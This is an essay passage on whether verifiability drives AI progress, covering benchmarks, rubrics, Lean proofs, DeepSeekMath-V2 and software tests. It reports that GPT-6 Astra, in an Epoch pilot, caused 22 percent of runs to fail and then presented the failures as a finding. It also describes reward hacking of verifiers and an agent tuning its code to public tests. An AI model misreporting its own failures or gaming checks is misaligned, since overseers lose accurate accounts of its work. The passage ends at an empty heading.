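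OpenAI chose these tests and ran them itself, and scores depend heavily on the setup. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Arc Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9 percent on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a particularly powerful set of tools. With the standard tools, the model scored 63 percent, a difference larger than any gain in the table.

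Progress can also differ between two checkable fields. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and computes separate versions for single fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee writes that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a similar split on 206 tasks from commercially valuable fields. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model overall but bad at software engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic can both run a test suite or check an answer key, so if verifiability alone decided where models improve, their models should be strong in the same fields.

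### Work that people have to grade

For most office work, the best evidence comes from tests in which people judge the results. An early one was OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that in 2025 no model outperformed people at every job task. Software development was among the jobs where evaluators usually preferred the best models' work, so models did well at software even when people graded the results.

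The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, although the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the later figure at 15.8 percent.

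Whether that is fast depends on the measure. The success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, but by the measure in the table above, the models gained only 14 percent of the remaining points. The verifier's law doesn't specify which measure to use, so both its defenders and its critics can cite these results.

Some of the rise came from better equipment. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the agents could now operate graphical programs directly and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second AI agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work. Even so, none of the three published examples from the best model would have passed as finished work.

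These tests still leave out much of what makes office work hard to check. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark, and found that their tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained. In an ordinary job, someone first has to work out what the task is.

Epoch tried to get closer to ordinary work by testing models on its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task, with no human help.

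Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study.

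A score of 65 percent is much further from a usable result than it sounds. Suppose a job has ten essential requirements, and a model has a 65 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It then completes the whole job about 1 percent of the time. If its chance of meeting each requirement rises to 82 percent, it completes the job about 14 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, about 60 percent of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how an employer could see almost no benefit during years of steady progress, then a large one quite suddenly.

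The November round tested newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

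The results give the thesis mixed support. As it predicts, the models were weakest where success is hardest to define. But if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved from 65 to 82 percent between one version and the next, gaining about half of the points it had left to gain. That is a faster gain than GPT-6 Astra made on either coding test in the table, even though people had to grade this work by hand.

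Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the models look worse. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a test drops each task once AI has mastered it, the results will cover only tasks AI has not mastered, even as AI improves.

### What benchmarks leave out

Wei conceded that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular if its tasks are hard to check. In discussing the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects, Hong and colleagues write that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models to do well on them.

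These biases have different effects. Suppose AI improves equally at 50 checkable and 50 uncheckable skills, but benchmarks cover 45 of the checkable ones and only 5 of the others. Nine tenths of the recorded successes will be in checkable skills, so people who follow the news will conclude that AI is improving mainly there. A careful comparison would still show no difference, because the average gain per measured skill is the same in both groups. Training to the benchmark distorts the comparison more, because it raises scores above what the models can do elsewhere.

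The remedy is to grade more work by hand. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes giving AI tasks that people regularly do at work, judging the results subjectively and repeating the test as models improve. A researcher at Epoch tried this in February 2026, and the AI agents failed every task. Such tests take a lot of work, so few exist, and they cover too few tasks to represent office work in general, with only eleven tasks at one research group.

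Creative work is harder still to track, because people disagree about what is good. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make, with no further guidance, and judged the resulting video to be about as good as a human expert's, though this is one person's opinion of one video. Mollick also thinks the remaining gaps no longer involve simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. If so, a benchmark that counts errors will miss both the gaps and any progress in closing them.

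### Easy to check and still hard

Some tasks are easy to check but still hard for AI. In the video game Slay the Spire, where the player builds a deck of cards and fights with it, a program can instantly check whether a run was won. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent at that level but only 17 percent at the highest difficulty, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent. A win is just as easy to check at either level, so verifiability can't explain the drop in the model's win rate.

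The length of a task and the expertise it requires matter too. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. According to results quoted in The College Fix's *Far from human level*, every agent tested scored zero on the hardest tier, which requires long chains of reasoning and deep knowledge of a field. Such tasks may also be harder to check, but a model that never succeeds at them would learn nothing even from a perfect verifier.

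Forecasts can be checked objectively, but only once the outcome is known, which for next year's inflation means waiting a year. A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since an event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten. Forecasters therefore use the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over many questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best language model in its ForecastBench comparison and 0.081 for expert human forecasters, where lower is better. Developers can train a model on past questions instead of waiting, but its earlier training data may already include the outcomes.

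Karpathy, whose earlier essay called verifiability the best predictor of automation, has since added another condition. In an interview published in April 2026, he says that a model's strengths come from some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care" (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). Language models were once notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Few tasks are easier to check, but models kept failing until developers fixed the problem. Karpathy also notes that a company may leave out many other checkable tasks because they have little economic value.

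Karpathy uses chess to show how a lab's attention can improve a model's abilities. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and he attributes much of the improvement to OpenAI's decision to add a large amount of chess to the training data. Some people had taken the improvement as a sign of general progress. A program can easily check a chess game, but on Karpathy's account checking contributed little to the gain, because the model learned from examples.

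The published summary of the interview turns this into a formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value.

An AI model wrote the summary, which Karpathy read and posted with the transcript, so the formula may be more exact than Karpathy intended. Multiplying the factors would mean that a skill cannot spike at all if one factor is zero, which is too strong. Economic value also seems to matter mostly because it attracts attention, since companies train for what customers will buy. Because nobody has measured any of the four factors, the formula can fit almost any result. It does suggest a useful prediction that a checkable field the large companies have ignored should improve quickly once someone builds a training environment for it. Karpathy recommends that startup founders look for such fields.

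### Other explanations

Companies may care about mathematics and programming for reasons other than verifiability. AI might have improved in these fields because they are digital, because the internet has a lot of relevant text, or because customers wanted it to.

Whether a task is digital can't explain the differences described so far, because a chart, a tax memo and a research plan are all as digital as a program. It may matter a great deal when comparing digital work with physical work, where each attempt takes time and moves real objects.

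The supply of text does not explain the ranking either. The internet has far more ordinary prose than formal mathematics, so if text were decisive, writing should have improved more than theorem proving. But text does affect a model's initial ability, and training with a check works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. The large supply of public code probably helped programming in this way.

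Commercial demand helps explain why AI has improved at programming, but it is a poor explanation for the progress in mathematics. Companies pay a lot for software but very little for proofs. If demand determined progress, AI should also have improved more at general office work than at mathematics, since far more people do office work. AI companies do gain publicity from solving famous problems, but mathematics attracts them partly because everyone can agree that a problem has been solved.

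Attention is harder to separate from verifiability. A company that wants quick results will choose tasks with good checks, build more training environments for them and hire people who know the field. In that case, verifiability causes progress partly by attracting attention. But the chess example and the different strengths of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that attention also affects progress independently of verifiability.

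The best way to isolate the effect of verifiability is to compare two qualities of the same work, one that can be checked and one that can't. Karpathy finds that AI-written code usually works but is often bloated, repetitive and awkwardly organized, and that models are very bad at simplifying programs. Working code and elegant code are both digital, appear in the same public collections and come from models trained by the same companies. But tests can show that code works, not that it is elegant, and Karpathy suspects that training doesn't adequately reward elegance. This is one programmer's impression, and customers may also care less about elegance than about working software. Still, the difference supports the thesis, and most of the rival explanations can't easily account for it.

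### Learning by imitation

Fluent conversation is the largest success that the thesis did not predict, since there is no answer key for a good conversation. Language models learned to write fluently by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of human text, then learned to be helpful from people's examples and preferences.

Next-token prediction has an automatic check, because the training program compares each prediction with the token that came next. That check measures whether the model's output resembles what a person wrote, even if that text was false, useless or unkind. If resemblance counts as verification, then every task with recorded examples is verifiable, and verifiability no longer distinguishes mathematics from poetry.

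Researchers next trained models on human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model on answers that people had written. They then had people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward to train the first model further with reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The second model computed the reward automatically, but the reward measured what people liked, and no rule could have determined whether an answer was correct.

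Karpathy allows for this in his original essay. He says that tasks without a check must improve through imitation, which he calls a weaker method, or through the "magic" of generalization. Imitation works well for conversation because there are so many examples and talking about as well as a person is good enough. It helps less when nobody has yet done what the model should do, whereas a check can still confirm a success. For example, GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other. The best earlier bound was 240, so there was no existing proof to copy.

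### Does practice on checkable tasks help with others?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics did not show similar gains in other areas. If practice in mathematics made a model better at everything, it would matter less which tasks have checks.

They then trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The versions trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains well to other fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. So practising against a check seems to transfer better than imitating solutions, at least for that model. But the other tasks, such as science questions, coding and following instructions, were also scored automatically. The experiment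 therefore shows transfer from one checkable task to others, and gives much less evidence about design or research judgment.

GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest limited transfer from mathematics to other fields. The model solved nearly all of FrontierMath but barely improved on medicine and life science. This is weak evidence, because the scores reflect all of the model's training, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of practice in mathematics. In Epoch's November results, two models with nearly the same index score finished 17 points apart, which suggests that skill at benchmarks doesn't transfer fully to real work either.

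### Turning judgment into a check

Developers can also try to build a check where none exists. Karpathy thinks almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests using a council of language models to judge writing. A more structured method is a rubric, a list of specific requirements written for each task. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to mention a dangerous drug interaction and recommend urgent care. A language model checks the answer against each requirement, and the reward is a weighted total of the requirements met.

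*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing rubric rewards with the simpler method of having a language model give each answer one overall rating. The best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that itself uses rubrics, and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing because those questions have an answer key. A model trained on rubrics could improve on HealthBench just by learning what rubric graders reward.

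For example, a longer answer is more likely to include the items on a rubric, even if a patient would find it confusing. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench Professional scores for length, and uses another of its models, GPT-5.4, to grade the answers.

A judge can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) distinguish reliability (getting the same result each time) from validity (measuring what one intended to measure). A ten-word spelling test is very reliable, since all markers will agree on the score, but it is a poor measure of how well a student writes. A reliable judge with poor validity is especially risky in training, because the model being trained can exploit the judge's consistent errors.

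Language models also have known biases as judges. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Training with such a judge would reward a model for writing the way it already does. In the programming experiments described earlier, replacing real tests with a language model's predictions lowered scores, though much less with the larger judge. Better judges should reduce the loss, and those available in late 2026 are far stronger than the ones in those experiments.

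Rubrics also cover only what their writers thought of. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, describes a client who asks whether to sell her home in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that on either date she would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not warn her that she would lose the tax break if the sale fell through and was delayed past around the end of August 2027. The response would still have matched an answer key to her question. Once an expert notices the omission, a rubric can include it, and every later attempt at that case is easy to check. But expert work is scarce, and each new kind of case needs more of it.

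### What "determines" can mean

The claim that verifiability determines where AI improves is wrong if it means that AI cannot improve without an automatic check of success, because AI has become fluent in conversation without one. The gains on freelance projects and on Epoch's own work are also counterexamples, unless rubrics and model judges produced them. Companies rarely publish enough about their training to settle that.

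If the law means that a good check is enough for AI to improve at a task, then the hardest setting of Slay the Spire and counting the letters in "strawberry" are counterexamples. The game is too difficult for current models, and developers may not have trained them to count letters. Wei's version of the law covers only "solvable" tasks, but it gives no way to predict how long it will be before AI can solve one.

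Verifiability is best seen as one strong cause of AI's improvement among several. A good check lets a developer use computing time to improve a model without paying a person to judge each attempt, and it can take the model beyond the examples people have provided. How much a check helps depends on whether the model already succeeds sometimes, how many attempts the developer can afford and whether anyone chooses to train on the task. The record since 2024 can't show how large the effect is, because the fields with the best checks also received much of the attention. A fairer test would take two equally neglected fields, one with an automatic check and one without, give them the same training budget and have people grade the results in both.

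## How verifiable is theorem proving?

GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath's hardest problems, but a program can grade that benchmark by comparing answers with a key. Research mathematicians mostly produce proofs, which are harder to check. People who call mathematics verifiable may mean matching a final answer, judging a proof written in prose, or checking a formal proof.

| Activity | Judge | What a pass establishes |
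|---|---|---|
| Matching a final answer | A program with an answer key | The answer is right, though the reasoning may not be |
| Judging a prose proof | An expert or a trained model | The judge found no serious flaw |
| Checking a formal proof | A proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms |

A program can easily check a numerical answer against a known one, but a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't end in a number it could check this way. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

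Prose proofs take experts a long time to judge because authors skip the steps they consider obvious and the reader has to fill them in. In 1908, a prize of 100,000 gold marks was offered for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic notes that it attracted 621 incorrect attempts in the first year.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A formal proof leaves nothing for the reader to fill in. In most programming languages, every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the computer rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. Here is a complete example:

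```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the theorem that, for any two statements P and Q, if h is a proof of "P and Q", then "Q and P" also holds. The second line is the proof. It makes a pair from the right half of h, which proves Q, and the left half, which proves P. The pair has the type Q ∧ P, which matches the theorem, so Lean accepts it. If the halves were in the other order, the type would be P ∧ Q and Lean would reject the proof, although a human reader would hardly notice the mistake.

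Long proofs contain a huge number of these steps, so people use tactics, small programs that find the steps and write the expression. A tactic may have bugs, and a language model choosing tactics may pick the wrong ones, but the kernel checks whatever they produce. Only the kernel has to be correct, and it is small enough for experts to read and for other programmers to rebuild independently. The kernel can still have bugs. According to Trail of Bits, the one described earlier affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

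The kernel also accepts axioms without proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, but anyone can add more. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) allows an axiom that proves any statement, so that it can state a huge theorem about groups without proving it. This shortcut is reasonable for writing down statements, but the kernel would also accept any false statement proved with that axiom. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can easily rule out such an axiom.

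### What the kernel cannot settle

A reader also has to make sure that the formal statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes are exactly 2 apart, like 11 and 13. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

```lean
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ,
    p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2
```

In words, for any number N there are two different primes above N whose difference is at most 2. Two different odd primes are at least 2 apart, so with ordinary subtraction this would be the twin prime conjecture. But p and q are natural numbers, and Lean replaces a negative difference between natural numbers with 0. For N = 100, p = 101 and q = 1,009 qualify, because 101 − 1,009 becomes 0. Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, so the same trick works for every N and the proof takes a few lines. The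 kernel would be right to accept that proof, but it wouldn't establish anything about twin primes. Replacing the condition on the difference with q = p + 2 fixes the statement.

This kind of mistake is especially dangerous when the same model writes both the statement and the proof. If training rewards every proof the kernel accepts, it favors statements that are easy to prove, including wrong translations of hard ones.

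How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but the classification of finite simple groups, which van Doorn stated, is much longer. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, 16 families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The statement is long because each entry needs a formal definition.

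In these definitions, letting in too much is a more dangerous mistake than leaving something out, so readers should check for it most carefully. If someone defined the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no valid proof of it could exist. But if someone defined one of the families so broadly that it included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the kernel would accept a proof.

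The kernel doesn't measure importance either. It checks proofs of 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's theorem by the same rules, and a computer could prove worthless theorems forever.

### Why a nearly finished proof earns nothing

Wiles needed a year to repair the gap in his original proof, and until then a kernel would have rejected it just as it would reject nonsense. If only complete proofs are rewarded, reward is sparse, meaning that most attempts at a hard theorem receive none. As described earlier, a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on a model's weights.

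Partly correct proofs are hard to score. Lean reports where a proof fails, and a model can use the error message to try again. But the number of correct lines doesn't measure progress. A model could fill a file with true but irrelevant lemmas (smaller theorems used along the way), or use one valid step to reduce the theorem to a lemma that is just as hard to prove.

Splitting the theorem into subgoals reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose a theorem needs three lemmas, and a model has a 10 percent chance of proving each one per attempt. If it must prove all three in the same attempt, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If it works on them separately and keeps each proof the kernel accepts, it needs about 10 attempts per lemma, or 30 in total, and training can reward each proof separately. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) around reinforcement learning with subgoals.

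The hard part is choosing the lemmas. Work on a false lemma is wasted, and a true one may be harder to prove than it looks. In the Fermat project, according to Anthropic, other Claude agents usually checked that a proposed statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. One agent noticed that a lemma labeled as a few days' work depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. A bad lemma could not make the final theorem wrong, however, because the kernel checks the whole chain.

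Another response to sparse reward is to train a grader that gives partial credit. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from such a grader, whereas AlphaProof learned from the kernel. Papers from November 2025 describe both systems.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system inspired by AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A theorem prover has no opponent, so it needs a large supply of problems instead. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then practiced proving these statements, and Lean checked its proofs.

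Many of the translations were probably unfaithful, but this matters little in training, because a mistranslated problem is still precise and the kernel can still check a proof correctly. The faulty twin prime theorem above would be a good exercise, and would do harm only if someone presented its proof as a proof of the conjecture.

When a problem was very hard, AlphaProof generated many variants of it and trained on those before returning to the original. Some variants are likely to be easier, so they can provide the first successes that reinforcement learning needs.

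AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, including the hardest one. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the combined result was the first by AI at the level of a silver medalist. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, while students get nine hours for all six. The AlphaProof paper also reports limitations on other kinds of difficult problems (Nature Asia).

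### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in prose, so DeepSeek first had to build a judge. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these grades. Its reward was

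1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|.

If the experts gave a proof 0.5, the verifier could still earn full reward by predicting 0.5 and reporting an error that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgment. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. Part of that improvement may only reflect the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier scores highly.

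The model that writes the proofs also grades its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's grade for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the accuracy of its self-assessment. A hopeless proof receives 0.24 if the model correctly explains what is wrong with it, and 0 if the model calls it perfect. With an accurate self-assessment, a proof with minor errors receives 0.62 and a correct proof receives 1. The reward therefore gives partial credit, whereas a kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, and the model does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it submits.

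As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the verifier write many independent reports on each proof, then used the meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws were real. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest grade any report gave, the proof received that grade. If no report found a real flaw, the proof received a grade of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

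For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Repeated checking works well if the verifier misses errors at random. Even if each check has only a 5 percent chance of detecting a certain flaw, 64 independent checks have about a 96 percent chance of catching it. But if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, more checks won't help.

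Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

Shao and colleagues also mention two other systems that did well on the 2025 IMO. Seed-Prover solved five problems in Lean, and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level in prose. So success at this level didn't require a formal check. Expert grades and a trained verifier were enough, at least for proofs of a few pages that experts could read afterwards. Experts can't easily grade proofs of several thousand pages for training or confirm that the final proof is correct.

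### What checking cost in 2026

The Fermat project showed that subgoals can work on a large scale. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), its developers' laboratory, describes the platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, which people and agents can work on in parallel. The final tree contained 29,511 theorems, supported by about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files.

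Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to formalize Fermat's theorem, checked the result himself. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library, on a machine with 96 processor cores. The check took a lot of computation, but Buzzard did not have to follow the proof's 13 million lines.

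Writing the formal proof was the expensive part. Buzzard received £1 million for five years of work and wonders whether Anthropic spent more in 11 days. Anthropic has not published the cost, but at an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, the six billion output tokens would cost $300,000, not counting salaries or the text the agents had to read. Smaller projects need far less. In an Anthropic experiment, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize a proof of Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

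Buzzard also writes that the Fermat formalization adds essentially nothing to mathematics itself, since he was already 99.9 percent sure that the proof was right. He is excited that computers may soon check much of the research literature, including papers that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In a Lean community discussion (2024), one participant thought it would be hopeless for people to formalize anything so long, but that AI might soon manage it. Formalizing one major component, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that FormaTheoria, an AI system from a team led by Tsinghua University, formalized that theorem and three others in about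 seven months.

The company Axiom Math then formalized the whole classification in 24 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found in the literature were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 differences from the published record were serious enough for Axiom to single out.

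The most serious gap concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the proof. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces it to a 1986 paper by the mathematician John Walter, which relied on a claim that a certain construction never leads outside a certain class of groups. The group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap. Cook writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

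The mistake had stood in a central paper for 40 years, so expert reading is not a perfect verifier, even for a theorem on which many others depend. The conclusion was correct, however, and most of the other errors were trivial. A failed formalization does not by itself show that a paper is wrong, because the translator may not have found the intended argument. In this case, the counterexample confirmed the mistake.

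AI companies now also publish formal proofs of new results. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a particular line. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the lower bound on the share that do from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Two of the company's mathematicians checked the paper and wrote a short explanation for experts, and Claude also produced a formal proof.

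### Proof and understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a September 2026 declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

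The medalists' argument describes a specification gap between solving a problem and understanding it. Solving a famous problem used to be a good test of understanding because it usually required new ideas. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified those ideas, and eventually put them into textbooks. If AI produces the solution, the problem can be solved without anyone learning anything. The medalists worry that mathematicians will face so many "true/false" statements that they have no time to study and explain the ideas behind them. They also object to companies rushing to announce results without a proper account of earlier research.

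Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters in practice because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know. This applies to formal proofs too, since somebody has to decide which statement to give the computer and recognize when that statement is wrong.

Some mathematicians disagreed with the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn a lot by working on problems they fail to solve. As a child, he tried to prove Fermat's theorem and discovered a useful fact about sequences of powers instead. But he argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to call either attitude wrong.

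In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, so formally verified proofs by machines would simply give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), Pachter likewise argues that the mathematical community doesn't treat understanding as its main goal.

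These replies weaken the charge that AI companies brought new values into mathematics, but the gap remains, because a kernel can confirm a proof but not that anyone understands it. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without becoming good at the rest of mathematics. The verifier's law gives a reason to expect such an imbalance, at least for a while, since proofs can be checked automatically and explanations can't. Developers could have experts grade explanations, much as DeepSeek had them grade proofs. But developers can test a proof grader against formal proofs, whereas they can test an explanation grader only by finding out whether people understood the explanations.

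## How verifiable is software?

Most programs have no proof of correctness, so developers check them by running them. The Python function below should return the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value when the numbers are sorted.

```python
def median(values):
    values.sort()
    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

It sorts the list and returns the number at the middle position. A developer might test it on three lists:

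```python
assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([9, 7, 8, 1, 2]) == 7
```

The function passes all three tests, which run every line of it, but it is wrong. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of the median, 2.5, which is the average of the two middle values. The tests miss this error because their lists all have an odd number of entries. The function also rearranges the caller's list. If the list held temperatures from Monday to Sunday, the caller could no longer tell from it which day each temperature belonged to. A test that checks only the returned number can't detect this, whatever list it uses.

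A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, can reject code with mismatched types, but it wouldn't help here because this function correctly takes a list of numbers and returns a number. The three tests are unit tests, which run one piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Hidden tests do the same, but whoever writes the code can't see them and so can't tailor the code to them. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes hundreds of bugs from open-source projects and checks proposed fixes with hidden tests from the people who originally fixed the bugs.

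Knowing that some tests are hidden can change what an agent does. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a program for finding patterns in text, using a public set of speed tests. The gains were largely specific to those tests. After Luu warned the agent that there was also a hidden set, it made its improvements more general, and the program ran acceptably fast on the hidden set.

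### Quick and repeatable feedback

If a set of tests takes 10 seconds to run, a thousand copies running in parallel can check 360,000 attempts in an hour, not counting the time it takes to write the code. The robot arm in the earlier example made 44 attempts in an hour.

Test results are also fairly consistent. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) ran two sets of tests three times on each patch in its sample of 90. It replaced only four patches because of mismatched results, and three of those replacements were unnecessary.

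Agents can use this feedback while they work. DoltHub (2025), a software company, describes the usual loop. The agent writes some code and tries to compile it. If that fails, it reads the error messages and edits the code until it compiles. It then runs the tests, reads any failures and goes back to editing. It can repeat this loop hundreds of times without a person, stopping when every test passes and the code does whatever the tests check.

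### Would anyone merge the code?

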